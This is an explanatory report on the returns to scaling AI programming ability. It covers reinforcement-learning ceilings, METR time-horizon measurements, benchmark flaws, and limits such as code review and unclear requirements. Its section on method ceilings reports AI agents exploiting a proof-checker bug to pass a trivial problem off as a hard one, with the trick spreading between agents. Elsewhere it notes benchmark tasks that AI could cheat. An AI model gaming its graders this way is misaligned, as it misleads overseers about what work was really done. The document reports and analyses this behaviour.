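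### How reinforcement learning uses up its own lessons

In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a model makes several attempts at a problem and a program scores each one. Training then makes attempts that scored above the group's average more likely, and the others less likely. The model doesn't need human solutions to copy, so it can in principle find better solutions than people have written.

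This method has a built-in cause of diminishing returns. The model learns nothing from a group of attempts that all succeed or all fail, because none is better than the group's average. With groups of 16 attempts, nearly every group contains both successes and failures if the model solves the problem half the time. Only 15% of groups do if its success rate is 99% or 1%, and only 1.6% do if it is 0.1%. As the model improves, it learns less and less from its old problems and may still learn almost nothing from the hardest ones, so developers need a steady supply of problems of intermediate difficulty.

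Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours (hours of work by one AI chip) on measuring how performance rises during this stage. They trained models mostly on mathematics problems, held back 1,000 problems for testing, and fitted the results with an S-shaped curve:

R = R0 + (A − R0) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

- R is the pass rate after C GPU-hours, and R0 is the pass rate at the start.
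- A is the ceiling, the pass rate that the curve approaches with unlimited training.
- C_mid is the number of GPU-hours at which the model has made half of its total gain.
- B determines how steeply the curve rises around that midpoint.

(A and B are unrelated to the constants in the Chinchilla formula.)

Their longest run used a model with 8 billion parameters. From the first 50,000 GPU-hours they estimated A = 0.645, B = 1.70 and C_mid = 10,909, and they used these values to predict the next 50,000. The calculation takes two steps:

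1. At 50,000 hours, C_mid/C is 0.218. Raised to the power 1.70, this is 0.075, so the model has made 1/1.075, or 93.0%, of its total gain.
2. At 100,000 hours, C_mid/C is 0.109. Raised to the same power, this is 0.023, so the share is 97.7%.

Doubling the training should therefore have added less than 5% of the total gain. When Khatri and colleagues continued the run, the results closely followed this prediction. After 100,000 hours, unlimited further training could have raised the pass rate by at most 1.5 percentage points, which is less than the 2-point margin of error in their estimate of the ceiling.

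They also trained one model on mathematics and programming together. Programming improved quickly at first, then slowly over a long period. Its curve had a ceiling of 0.615 and reached its midpoint after 1,675 hours, compared with 2,896 for mathematics, but was much less steep. By the formula, reaching 99% of the total gain takes about three times as much training as reaching 90% in mathematics, and about nine times as much in programming.

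### What raised the ceiling and what only sped up training

Some changes to the method moved the ceiling itself:

| Change | Ceiling before | Ceiling after | Midpoint before | Midpoint after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Much larger model (Llama-4 Scout) | 0.610 | 0.710 | 2,542 hours | 4,242 hours |
| Longer outputs (32,000 tokens instead of 14,000) | 0.610 | 0.645 | 2,542 hours | 11,272 hours |
| Larger batches (2,048 instead of 768) | 0.610 | 0.645 | 2,542 hours | 10,909 hours |

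All three reached their midpoint later, so a developer who compared short runs could easily have rejected the longer outputs or larger batches. The larger model was slower only when measured against its own higher ceiling, and it surpassed the smaller model's performance with a sixth of the reinforcement learning.

One ceiling came from rounding errors, which made the software that generated answers and the software that trained the model calculate slightly different probabilities. In an earlier version of the method, more precise arithmetic in the model's last layer raised the ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61. Someone who saw only the curve from before this change might have concluded that the model was near the limit of its ability.

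Other changes mainly affected speed. Sending each update to the answer-generating chips immediately, instead of waiting for a whole batch, reduced idle time but barely changed the ceiling. The order of the training problems and how the scores were averaged also mostly affected speed. Changes that affect speed can't always be cleanly separated from those that affect the ceiling, because the benefit of one choice depends on the others. Once Khatri and colleagues had combined all their improvements, undoing any single one, including the arithmetic fix, left the 8-billion-parameter model's ceiling almost unchanged. In slides about the study, they warn that longer training cannot make up for a method's low ceiling.

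Developers could at first expand reinforcement learning without adding much to total computation, because it was such a small part of training. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a Chinese model of early 2025, used 100,000 GPU-hours for reinforcement learning, equal to 3.75% of its pretraining computation. By 2026, according to Genewein and colleagues, the later stages of training had started to match and overtake pretraining. Raising reinforcement learning from 3.75% to 100% of pretraining computation is a 27-fold increase, but it less than doubles the total. Another 27-fold increase would multiply the total by about 14. Some of the rapid progress since 2024 may therefore have come from an opportunity that developers can use only once.

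### How much of the levelling-off comes from the formula

A pass rate cannot exceed 100%, so its gains must eventually level off. The S-shaped formula also assumes that they level off in a particular way. Khatri and colleagues searched only for ceilings between 45% and 80%, so their method could not have produced an estimate of 95%, whatever the data.

A power law, the type of curve that the Chinchilla formula uses, put the ceiling at 100% when fitted to the same run between 1,500 and 50,000 hours. Leaving out the first 5,000 hours lowered that estimate to 74%, while the S-shaped curve gave 64.5% both times. The run leveled off near 65%, so the S-shaped curve was right in this case. But before the flattening was visible, the predicted ceiling depended more on the choice of formula than on the data.

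*Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Tan, Geng and colleagues, 2025) describes diminishing returns differently. The researchers trained 63 models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters and found that each tenfold increase in computation cut the failure rate by the same proportion. Taken literally, their formula sets no ceiling below 100% on the success rate. The two studies are compatible if Tan and colleagues observed mainly the steep middle of an S-shaped curve, which a power law can match.

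The researchers also found that larger models learned faster, but that the advantage shrank beyond 32 billion parameters. Their fitted formula puts a limit on how fast a model of any size can learn. Reusing the same problems 25 times did no noticeable harm, but reusing them 100 times led to overfitting, meaning that the model did worse on new problems. Training on mathematics barely improved programming, so a developer cannot count on progress in one to carry over to the other.

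In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) fitted two training runs with both an S-shaped curve and a straight line in the logarithm of computation, which has no ceiling. Both fitted the data almost perfectly. When they continued the runs to nearly twice the computation, the performance of a model trained only on mathematics stayed closer to the straight line, while that of a model trained on mathematics and programming bent towards a plateau. Predictions were also less reliable for programming tests than for mathematics tests.

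### How pretraining affects the later ceiling

Reinforcement learning starts from a pretrained model, so a plateau during reinforcement learning may reflect a weakness in pretraining. In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) studied this with chess, where it was feasible to vary both stages. They pretrained models with 5 million to 1 billion parameters on human games, then used reinforcement learning to train four of the model sizes on chess puzzles.

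Models with a lower pretraining loss almost always did better after the same amount of reinforcement learning. The absolute value of the rank correlation was between 0.93 and 0.99, depending on the amount of reinforcement learning. Models trained on more games also improved faster. The same pattern held for a language model with 1 billion parameters that Shen and colleagues trained on mathematics. Small reductions in pretraining loss can therefore be valuable even when their direct effect looks negligible.

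The best division of computation changed with the budget. For the smallest of these models, reinforcement learning's share in the best runs rose from 5% to 32% as the total increased. Shen and colleagues did not try to estimate most models' ceilings, because fitting an S-shaped curve gives a reliable estimate of the ceiling only when a run is long enough to approach it.

Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) compared thousands of already trained models in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*. For each amount of pretraining computation, they estimated the score that only the best 2% of models exceed. At 10^24 operations, that score was 83% on a test of following instructions, 56% on a test of broad knowledge, and 54% on the hardest problems of a mathematics test.

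On four of six tests, the scores attainable with a given amount of computation hardly changed between mid-2022 and March 2025. In mathematics they kept rising, because developers found better ways to train models after pretraining. Pretrained models scored far below the best finished models in mathematics, but close to them on knowledge tests. Zhang and colleagues included no programming test. Programming can be marked automatically, as mathematics can, so its attainable scores have probably risen too.

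### Returns from more computation at the time of use

If a model solves a problem with probability p on each independent attempt, the chance of at least one success in N attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^N. With p = 1%, 100 attempts give a 63% chance and 500 give 99%. In 2024 Bradley Brown and colleagues tested repeated attempts on SWE-bench Lite, a collection of real software bugs. The open model DeepSeek-Coder-V2 fixed 15.9% of them with one attempt each and 56% with 250.

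That is a large gain, but it took 250 times as much computation, which works out to about 17 percentage points for each tenfold increase. It also depends on someone being able to recognise the correct answer among 250 candidates. Good tests make this possible for some programs, but when the tests are weak, more attempts also produce more wrong programs that pass.

Returns diminish because attempts soon solve the easier problems and leave those with a tiny chance of success. Cheng and colleagues measured this with BoxNet, a planning puzzle. Before reinforcement learning, their model solved 3.8% of puzzles at the first attempt and only 34% within 1,024 attempts. If its chance had been 3.8% on every puzzle, 200 attempts at each would have solved nearly all of them. Solving so few in 1,024 attempts means that its chance per attempt was below one in a thousand on nearly half of the puzzles or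 more.

Reinforcement learning raised these figures to 9.9% and 51%. More often, it raised the share of problems solved on the first attempt but lowered the share solved within 1,024 attempts, especially in mathematics. On programming contest problems, the share solved within 1,024 attempts rose or fell depending on whether the training had included programming. Training can thus make a model more reliable while narrowing the range of problems it can solve with many attempts.

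The reason is that the model concentrates on fewer strategies. Cheng and colleagues found that the average number of different strategies in 16 answers to a question fell from 3.24 before training to 2.66 after. However, 12.7% of the later answers used a strategy that none of the earlier 16 had used. In one programming problem, all the earlier answers compared every pair of positions, while 11 of the later ones used binary search, which repeatedly halves the list. The model may already have used these strategies occasionally before training, since a strategy it uses 5% of the time would be missing from a set of 16 answers in 44% of cases.

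Shen and colleagues saw both effects in chess. On easy puzzles, training mostly made the model more likely to play good moves it already favored. On hard ones, it sometimes raised the probability of a correct move that had been very unlikely, but it also made wrong moves more likely. The models learned to consider more alternatives but not to look further ahead, and they still struggled with lines of more than five moves.

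A model can also spend more computation on a single answer. Genewein and colleagues think the gains from this are limited in today's models and soon plateau. The point where they plateau depends heavily on the model and the task. Khatri and colleagues usually let their model reason for about 12,000 tokens, while the session in which Anthropic's model found the 3SUM algorithm was about 1,300 times as long. Such long sessions are useful only if the model can notice its mistakes and build on partial results, because otherwise the extra tokens only give it more attempts.

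### Which ceilings would survive a change of method

Genewein and colleagues give a general reason why a method stops improving. Every practical learner has built-in assumptions about which patterns are likely. These assumptions save data and computation at first, but they can also exclude the best solutions, and no amount of further training will then find them. Further progress requires a different method. The ceilings that Khatri and colleagues measured are limits of this kind, and a cap due to human concepts, if one exists, is another. A model that could learn from its own experiments would not necessarily have either limit.

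The irreducible loss would remain under a new architecture, since no model can predict with certainty which of several possible words a person chose. But it would no longer matter for an AI programmer trained mainly on whether its programs work.

A more lasting limit comes from how the model's work is graded. If two programs pass every test, both get full marks, even if one is clear and the other is very hard to maintain, so training doesn't favor the clear one. A better learning algorithm would reach full marks sooner without fixing this, and it might also exploit flaws in the grading. Genewein and colleagues describe an experiment in which AI agents had to prove mathematical conjectures. One agent found a bug in the proof checker that let it replace a hard problem with a trivial one, and the trick quickly spread to other agents.

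Developers can raise this limit by improving the tests, for instance by also measuring speed, memory use and resistance to attack. For qualities that nobody knows how to measure, they would need a better grader before more training could help.

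## What programming tests show so far

A single training run can level off while AI as a whole keeps improving, because developers change their methods between models. Giving successive models the same tests therefore better shows whether AI is still getting better at programming. METR, a research non-profit, has kept the best-known record of this kind. It measures the length of the tasks an AI can complete, based on how long human experts take to do them.

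### How METR measures a time horizon

METR's tasks come mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Each has written instructions and a program that scores the result. The measurement has three stages:

1. **Timing people.** Skilled professionals attempt each task against the clock, typically about four to a task. METR averages the successful times (using the geometric mean) and calls the result the task's length. For 29% of the tasks it has no reliable timings and relies on an expert's estimate.
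2. **Testing the AI.** The AI gets the same instructions and attempts each task six times.
3. **Fitting a curve.** METR fits a formula that predicts the AI's chance of success from the length of the task.

The formula is:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = a − b × log2(t)

Here p is the chance of success on a task that takes a person t minutes, a reflects the AI's ability, and b determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The time horizon is the t at which p is 50%. Suppose a is 4 and b is 0.5. Then p is 50% when log2(t) is 8, so the horizon is 256 minutes, or a little over four hours. The same AI has at least an 80% chance of success only on tasks of up to 37 minutes, and at least a 99% chance only on tasks of up to 26 seconds. METR publishes 50% and 80% horizons but not 99% horizons, because measuring those would take many more tasks, all very short.

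A four-hour horizon measures difficulty, and the AI usually finishes such a task several times faster than a person would. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* also warns against equating the horizon with half a day of an employee's work, because the experts had never seen the projects before and their times resemble those of a new hire or a freelancer. A thousand one-hour problems also don't make a 1,000-hour task, because a manager could split them among a thousand workers.

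### The record from 2019 to 2026

In 2019 the language model GPT-2 had a horizon of about two seconds. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, introduced the measure and found that the horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since then. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, a revision of January 2026, enlarged the set of tasks from 170 to 228 and gave these estimates:

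| Model | Release | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 0.5 to 1.8 hours |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours | 1.2 to 3.4 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12.2 hours |

The revision left the doubling time since 2019 at seven months, but it shortened the doubling time since 2023 from 165 days to 131. Most of that change came from the new tasks, which lowered the estimates for GPT-4 and raised the one for GPT-5. The measured pace therefore depends partly on which tasks METR includes.

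Then METR began to run out of hard tasks. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, had a horizon of about 12 hours. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, an essay by a METR researcher, reports that the model solved 14 of the 19 software engineering tasks longer than eight hours at least some of the time. In May METR warned that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

Suppose an AI completes 80% of 16-hour tasks, the longest in the set. The formula gives it a horizon of 79 hours if b is 0.6 and 177 hours if b is 0.4, and no task in the set is long enough to show which is right.

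METR responded with much longer tasks on 20 November 2026, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues warn in the update's full title that these capabilities are also becoming harder to measure. According to Faisal's *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026), recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and the length of task they can manage is doubling about every 3.6 months. That is roughly a tenfold increase each year, compared with 3.3-fold at the older pace.

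The two figures are consistent with the earlier record. GPT-6 Astra came out a little over nine months after Opus 4.5. In that time, a 5.3-hour horizon would grow to 32 hours if it doubled every 3.6 months, but only to 13 hours if it doubled every seven. "About a week" is imprecise, though. The range for earlier models was often a factor of two in either direction, which would put a 40-hour horizon anywhere between 20 and 80 hours. The range could be wider here, since METR mostly estimated the human times for the new tasks instead of measuring them.

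### How small gains in accuracy become large gains in length

METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) suggested that task length is a useful measure because AI agents often had the skills for each step but struggled to complete many steps in a row.

The earlier example of a job made up of independent steps follows from a short formula. If an agent gets each of n steps right with probability r, and a single mistake ruins the whole task, its chance of finishing is r^n, which equals 50% when:

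n = ln(0.5) / ln(r)

| Success rate per step | Errors in 10,000 steps | Steps at even odds of finishing |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 100 | 69 |
| 99.5% | 50 | 138 |
| 99.75% | 25 | 277 |
| 99.9% | 10 | 693 |
| 99.99% | 1 | 6,931 |

Halving an AI's error rate per step doubles the length of the tasks it can complete. If the error rate halves every few months, task length grows exponentially, while accuracy per step rises towards 100% by smaller and smaller amounts. If each step takes a person one minute, going from GPT-4's four minutes to 40 hours means raising the success rate per step from 84% to 99.97%. The last tenfold increase, from four hours to 40, requires raising the success rate by only about a quarter of a percentage point.

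This arithmetic shows how the horizon could grow so fast, but real failures are less random than it assumes. METR tested GPT-5 on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, which is close to its horizon. GPT-5 succeeded in all six attempts on about a third of the tasks and failed in all six on another third. If its failures were independent, each attempt would have had about a 50% chance of success, and all six would have had the same result on only about 3% of tasks. GPT-5 evidently lacked something that certain tasks required. Agents can also notice and fix their own mistakes, which lets them finish longer tasks even if no single step becomes more accurate.

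### What independent checks of the record found

METR's formula assumes that each doubling of a task's length makes it harder for an AI by the same amount. In October 2026, the statisticians Nguyen and Fithian tested that assumption on METR's data for 228 tasks and 26 AIs in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*. They used a method from exam marking that estimates the difficulty of every question and the ability of every candidate together, and let the data determine how difficulty varies with length. They then divided the tasks into five groups and predicted each group from the other four. Their predictions were better than those based on METR's assumption on all 12 of their measures of accuracy.

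Nguyen and Fithian found that task difficulty rises steadily with task length except between about 2 and 30 minutes, where it hardly changes. Going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. Correcting for this mainly affects the estimates for models from around the time of GPT-4. For the strongest models, the methods nearly agree, and Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute that horizons have grown exponentially.

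The result matters more for forecasting. Nobody knows how difficulty changes beyond 30 hours, the length of the longest task in that set. If month-long tasks are barely harder for an AI than week-long ones, the horizon could jump from a week to a month with little improvement in the AI. If they are much harder, the horizon could stall while the AI keeps improving. A sudden bend in METR's chart, up or down, could therefore come from a change in either the AI or the tasks, and the chart alone would not show which.

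METR treats the time people need for each task as exactly known, although it may be based on a few people's times or on a guess. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a forum post of 29 November, carried the uncertainty in those times through the calculation. This widened the confidence intervals by 14%. Accounting for people's failed attempts raised the time horizons by 28% to 47%, and a systematic error as large as the differences between individual experts would shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version.

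An error that multiplies every horizon by the same factor does not change the growth rate, so only an error that varies with task length could distort the trend. ErnestScribbler describes one such error that he could not test, which is that METR may have given the harder tasks to stronger experts. If so, the long tasks are longer than they seem, and the horizon has grown faster than METR estimates.

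The 80% horizons are much less certain. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) found that fitting other reasonable curves would cut recent models' 50% horizons by up to 35% but raise their 80% horizons by up to 100%. Moss (2026), in *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, argues that the published 80% horizons are about ten times too long. He reasons that tasks of the same length vary greatly in difficulty, and the hard ones lower the horizon more than the easy ones raise it. The exact 80% figures are therefore a poor guide for anyone who needs an AI to be reliable.

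### Full benchmarks and unfinished abilities

Most programming benchmarks report the percentage of tasks solved, so they can't show much further improvement once models solve nearly all the tasks. HumanEval, which OpenAI published in 2021, consists of 164 short programming problems. The first model tested on it solved 29% on the first attempt, and by 2024 the leading models solved more than 90%. Programming contests have the same limit. At the 2025 world finals of the International Collegiate Programming Contest, an OpenAI system solved all 12 problems, one more than the best human team, so later models can improve on that result only by being faster or cheaper.

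Scores on a benchmark can also level off below 100% because some of its tasks are faulty. SWE-bench Verified contains 500 real bugs from open-source software, and an AI passes a task if its repair satisfies the project's tests. The best score had reached about 81% by November 2025 and was rising slowly. In February 2026, OpenAI reported an audit of 138 tasks that one of its models often failed. It found material faults in 59% of them, or about 82 tasks, such as tests that required details the task description never mentioned. A perfect programmer who followed the descriptions might therefore have scored only about 84%, so the faulty tasks partly explain the apparent plateau.

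Scores have since passed that level, with Anthropic reporting about 94% for Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. A model can pass a faulty test by guessing what the test's author wanted, or by remembering the original repair, which is public. OpenAI found that leading models could recite parts of some repairs from memory. A few extra points near the top of this benchmark may therefore reflect either better programming or more memorized repairs.

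Faulty tasks also affect time horizons, and can even lengthen them. For its January revision, METR removed 15 tasks and updated 53, mostly because their instructions were confusing, their scoring was wrong, or an AI could easily cheat. METR's formula is very sensitive to failures on easy tasks. A few failures on broken two-minute tasks can flatten the fitted curve, which shortens the 80% horizon but lengthens the 50% horizon, making the AI appear better at day-long tasks.

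Even a fair test may check only part of the job. When maintainers, the people responsible for an open-source project, reviewed AI repairs that had passed SWE-bench's tests, they rejected about half, according to *AI Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months, METR Study Shows* (2026). The reasons included poor code quality and breaches of the project's conventions. At that rate, even if a model scored 100%, only about half its repairs would be usable. METR also found that AI agents do substantially worse when people judge the whole result than when automatic checks score it.

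### Where AI programmers are weaker

METR's November update included a few tasks that depend on judgement. In one, models had to design new tests of AI for METR's own researchers to use. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that the researchers considered none of the designs useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Still, METR's rating of test designs has risen from "clearly below the bar" for the best models a year earlier to "borderline above the bar" for Claude Opus 5.5.

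Neither task is much like ordinary programming, but both, like deciding what to build, lack an automatic check that developers can train models against, so one would expect slower progress.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October the company's agents completed, without help, 46% of the tasks its researchers gave them that would take a person two to four hours. The rate was 79% for monitoring training runs but only 25% for writing the software that runs trained models for users, which Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, describes as complex inference coding. The agents' weak spots therefore include some kinds of programming, not only matters of taste.

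METR estimates that GPT-6 Astra has a 50% chance of completing a task that takes a person a week. In OpenAI's offices, the agents had a slightly lower than 50% chance of completing tasks that take about three hours, less than a tenth as long. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) makes a similar comparison using the length of task that agents complete 80% of the time. He puts this length at about 16 minutes inside OpenAI and about nine minutes inside Google, and finds that estimates based on METR's chart are 33 and 41 times as long, respectively.

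Part of Naam's gap may come from METR's 80% horizons. If Moss is right that they are ten times too long, a 33-fold gap shrinks to about threefold. His correction applies to the 80% figures, so it can't explain the gap at a 50% success rate. More likely causes are that real tasks come with vague instructions, depend on knowledge of a large codebase, and have no scoring program to define success. Some may even be impossible, since a researcher often doesn't know in advance whether an idea will work, and a person would fail at those too.

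Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, found a similar shortfall when six models were tested on real tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met the standard Epoch expects of its employees, not even the two that ranked highest on its benchmark-based index of general capability.

### Whether any series is levelling off

Scores on tests with a fixed maximum are levelling off, as they inevitably do near that maximum. HumanEval and the programming contests leave little or no room for improvement, and faults in SWE-bench Verified make its last few points hard to interpret.

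Time horizons show no clear sign of levelling off. In January, METR calculated a doubling time of 89 days for models since 2024. The November update gave 3.6 months, or about 110 days, but the longer doubling time is not clear evidence of a slowdown because the two figures come from different sets of tasks and different groups of models. The November figure is also within the range of 107 to 161 days that METR gave in January for the period since 2023.

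Progress on other measures has sped up. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found acceleration on three measures, concentrated in programming and mathematics, where developers can check answers automatically. It found none on WeirdML, where models have no outside tools, although it had only about a year of earlier data. METR estimates that progress on Anthropic's own benchmark index became 1.9 times as fast after October 2025, but has not established the cause, according to EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026). OpenAI's models have also begun to predict text better than the earlier trend implied, but two broad indexes of capability have not broken from their trends in the same way. METR's tentative explanation is that models differ in how much they gain from writing longer answers, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår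 förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026).

The figures from real work are harder to interpret. OpenAI's agents completed 23% of two-to-four-hour tasks in March and 46% in October. If success falls with length as in the example at the start of this section, with b at 0.5, that equals about two doublings of task length in seven months, close to METR's pace. Naam finds much slower growth between June and October in the length of tasks that the agents complete 80% of the time. Both could be true if the agents are getting better at hard tasks faster than they are becoming reliable on easy ones. Seven months of data from one company is too little to tell whether this is happening, and the figures could also reflect changes in which tasks the researchers delegate.

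There is hardly any data on how judgement has changed over time. METR has two verbal ratings a year apart and only a few tasks, and Matt Putz, who co-wrote the update, expects trends in such work to remain difficult to establish.

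## Limits that lie outside the programmer

A programmer who wrote perfect code instantly would still have to find out what people want, wait for test results and convince someone that the program is safe to use. These steps limit how much useful software even a superintelligence could produce.

### How much instant coding would help

In 1967 the computer designer Gene Amdahl pointed out that speeding up one part of a job leaves the other parts as slow as before. If a part takes up a share f of the total time and becomes k times faster, the whole job speeds up by this factor:

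speed-up = 1 / ((1 − f) + f/k)

Suppose a company takes 100 days to ship a product and spends 40 of them writing code. Coding ten times faster saves 36 days, so the company ships 1.56 times faster. Even instant coding would save only 40 days, so the company would ship 1.67 times faster. To ship ten times faster, it would also have to cut the other 60 days of work to 10.

Amdahl's law here limits how quickly one product can be finished. A company with thousands of AI programmers could also work on many products at once, so its total output could grow much more than 1.67-fold. This requires the other steps to happen in parallel too. If one manager has to approve every product, those approvals will limit how many the company can finish.

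### Requests that leave the answer open

Even a simple request can leave a lot undecided. Communications of the ACM's *How AI Raises the Bar for Developers* gives the example of a sorting program. To write a useful one, a programmer has to know which records to sort, by what key, where the data are, and what format the results should have. This information is often scattered over many documents or known only to a few engineers. If a request leaves 20 independent yes-or-no choices open, more than a million different programs fit it, and coding skill doesn't reveal which one the customer wants.

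Customers can't make a request complete just by making it longer. Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, argues that people can't state all their preferences because they are unaware of many of them. For example, a shop owner who asks for a faster checkout page may not think to add that it must still work for blind shoppers.

Heylighen himself replies that language models absorb many of these unstated preferences from human text. An AI that has read enough about web design would keep the page accessible without being asked. It can't learn from general text whether this shop would rather refund a late order or replace it, but it could ask, or build ten versions in a minute for the owner to try. Someone still has to choose, though. If the owner hasn't decided or two departments disagree, even a superintelligence can't find the right answer, because there isn't one yet.

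### Facts that take time to collect

Suppose 5% of a website's visitors buy something, and a new page might raise that to 5.1%. Purchases vary so much by chance that the site would have to show each version to about 750,000 people to have an 80% chance of detecting the improvement. With 100,000 visitors a day, the test takes 15 days, however good the programmer is. A superintelligence might choose better pages to test or learn more from old data, but it couldn't make new visitors arrive sooner.

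Other tests have to wait for physical processes. A programmer can test a payroll program's year-end calculations in seconds by changing the computer's clock. But how well software manages a car battery over ten years depends on how the battery ages. Genewein and colleagues point out that chemical reaction rates limit how fast anyone can confirm a prediction about the physical world. A good simulation could shorten the wait, but someone would first have to check it against real batteries.

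Running many copies of a program at once shortens some tests. To show with 95% confidence that a program fails less than once in 1,000 hours, someone has to run it for about 3,000 hours without a failure. A thousand copies could do this in three hours. But all thousand copies would pass even if the program slowly fills up its memory and crashes after a month.

Second Thoughts' *Intermediate Superintelligence* describes the same limit in human jobs: a support agent can only talk as fast as the customer.

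### What happened when a company doubled its output

Review takes time because people want to check a change before they rely on it. Programmers usually submit their work as a pull request, a proposed change that colleagues can review before it joins the main code. In June 2025 the technology chief of a mid-sized software company asked engineers to use AI to double the number of pull requests they completed, and the company did not limit spending on AI tools.

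*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) analysed 196,212 pull requests by 802 of the company's developers between January 2024 and April 2026. It compared each developer's output before and after they started using AI, and subtracted the change among colleagues whose AI use had stayed the same.

Output per active developer rose from 21.2 pull requests a month to 44.3, a 2.09-fold increase. Developers' own use of AI accounts for a roughly 1.5-fold increase. The rest of the increase came in early 2026 for all developers at once, so He and colleagues can't tell how much of it AI caused. The median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, so developers did not reach the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces. The share of changes later reversed did not rise.

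Human review did not keep up. The company's total number of pull requests tripled while the number of reviewers grew by only half, so each reviewer had twice as many to check. The share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that received a written comment from a person fell from 39% to 21%. The share that received automated review rose from 19% to 84%.

The company therefore got past the bottleneck partly by having people check less. The steady reversal rate is good evidence that quality did not suddenly collapse, but it would not reflect undetected security holes or code that becomes hard to maintain years later.

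The same thing may be happening elsewhere. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined public AI code from 224 organisations. People reviewed about 80% of the pull requests that showed no trace of AI, and the share was typically about 8 percentage points lower for pull requests that showed some. The gap disappears when the figures are weighted by contributor, so a few very productive people may account for it.

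### Why much more code led to few extra releases

Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from a year earlier, because people who seemed not to use AI in the same year might have been using it privately. They estimated the effects of three generations of tools separately and added them up:

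| What they counted | Output with AI tools, compared with none |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

Coding activity, measured in commits, rose by 180%, but releases rose by only 30%. The figure for lines of code may be inflated, since AI tends to write longer programs. Developers may also adopt new tools when they are about to be busy, in which case some of the extra commits would have happened without AI. To test this, Demirer and colleagues looked at Docker, a tool without AI, and found that commits rose by 23% after developers adopted it. Even if that whole increase came from busy developers, it would explain only a small part of the rise seen with AI.

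They explain the pattern with a model in which each stage combines the output of the previous stage with human work. When they fitted it to data on autocomplete, an early AI tool that only helps people type code, unlimited output at one stage could raise output at the next by at most this factor:

maximum gain = (1 − θ)^(σ/(σ − 1)) = 0.25^(−1/3) = 1.59

θ = 0.75 is how strongly a stage's output responds to the output of the stage before, and σ = 0.25 is how easily the earlier stage's output can replace human work (below 1 means not easily). Getting from lines of code to releases takes five such steps. Applying the model to all five implies that even unlimited code would raise releases by only about 9%.

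AI agents that work alongside a developer raised releases by 20%, so they probably also helped with later stages, as Demirer and colleagues suggest. Developers may also have spent the time they saved on reviewing and publishing, which the model leaves out. The 9% limit applies to AI that only writes code, and AI that takes over more of the process can exceed it.

The two studies differ on how much smarter models help. Demirer and colleagues found that early users of Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, made many more commits after the release of Claude Opus 4.5. The study by He and colleagues found that AI users gained no more than non-users after three major model releases, but by then few non-users were left to compare them with.

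More releases didn't lead to more use, either. The number of new apps on Apple's App Store rose from 30,000–50,000 a month to about 100,000 in April 2026. Yet the total number of ratings that each month's new apps received in their first three months didn't rise, and the share of new apps with fewer than ten ratings rose from about 79% to 86%. The new apps may be worse, or people may have no time to find and try them. If time is the limit, better programmers would mostly take users from each other.

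### Whether the returns to intelligence run out

Kording and Marinescu (2025), in *(Artificial) Intelligence Saturation and the Future of Work*, make a broader argument about the whole economy. Intelligence helps people make good use of physical things, such as machines and vehicles. Once they use these as well as possible, more intelligence adds nothing. They express this with a standard economic formula:

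Y = [τ × P^ρ + (1 − τ) × I^ρ]^(1/ρ)

Y is total output, P is the physical input, I is intelligence, and τ sets the relative importance of the two. The result depends on ρ. If ρ is below zero, the inputs are complements, meaning that each is of little use without the other. If ρ is between zero and one, they are substitutes, and more of one can make up for a lack of the other. With P fixed at 1 and τ at one half, output grows like this:

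| Intelligence | Output if complements (ρ = −1) | Output if substitutes (ρ = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 1.82 | 4.3 |
| 100 | 1.98 | 30 |
| Unlimited | 2 | Unlimited |

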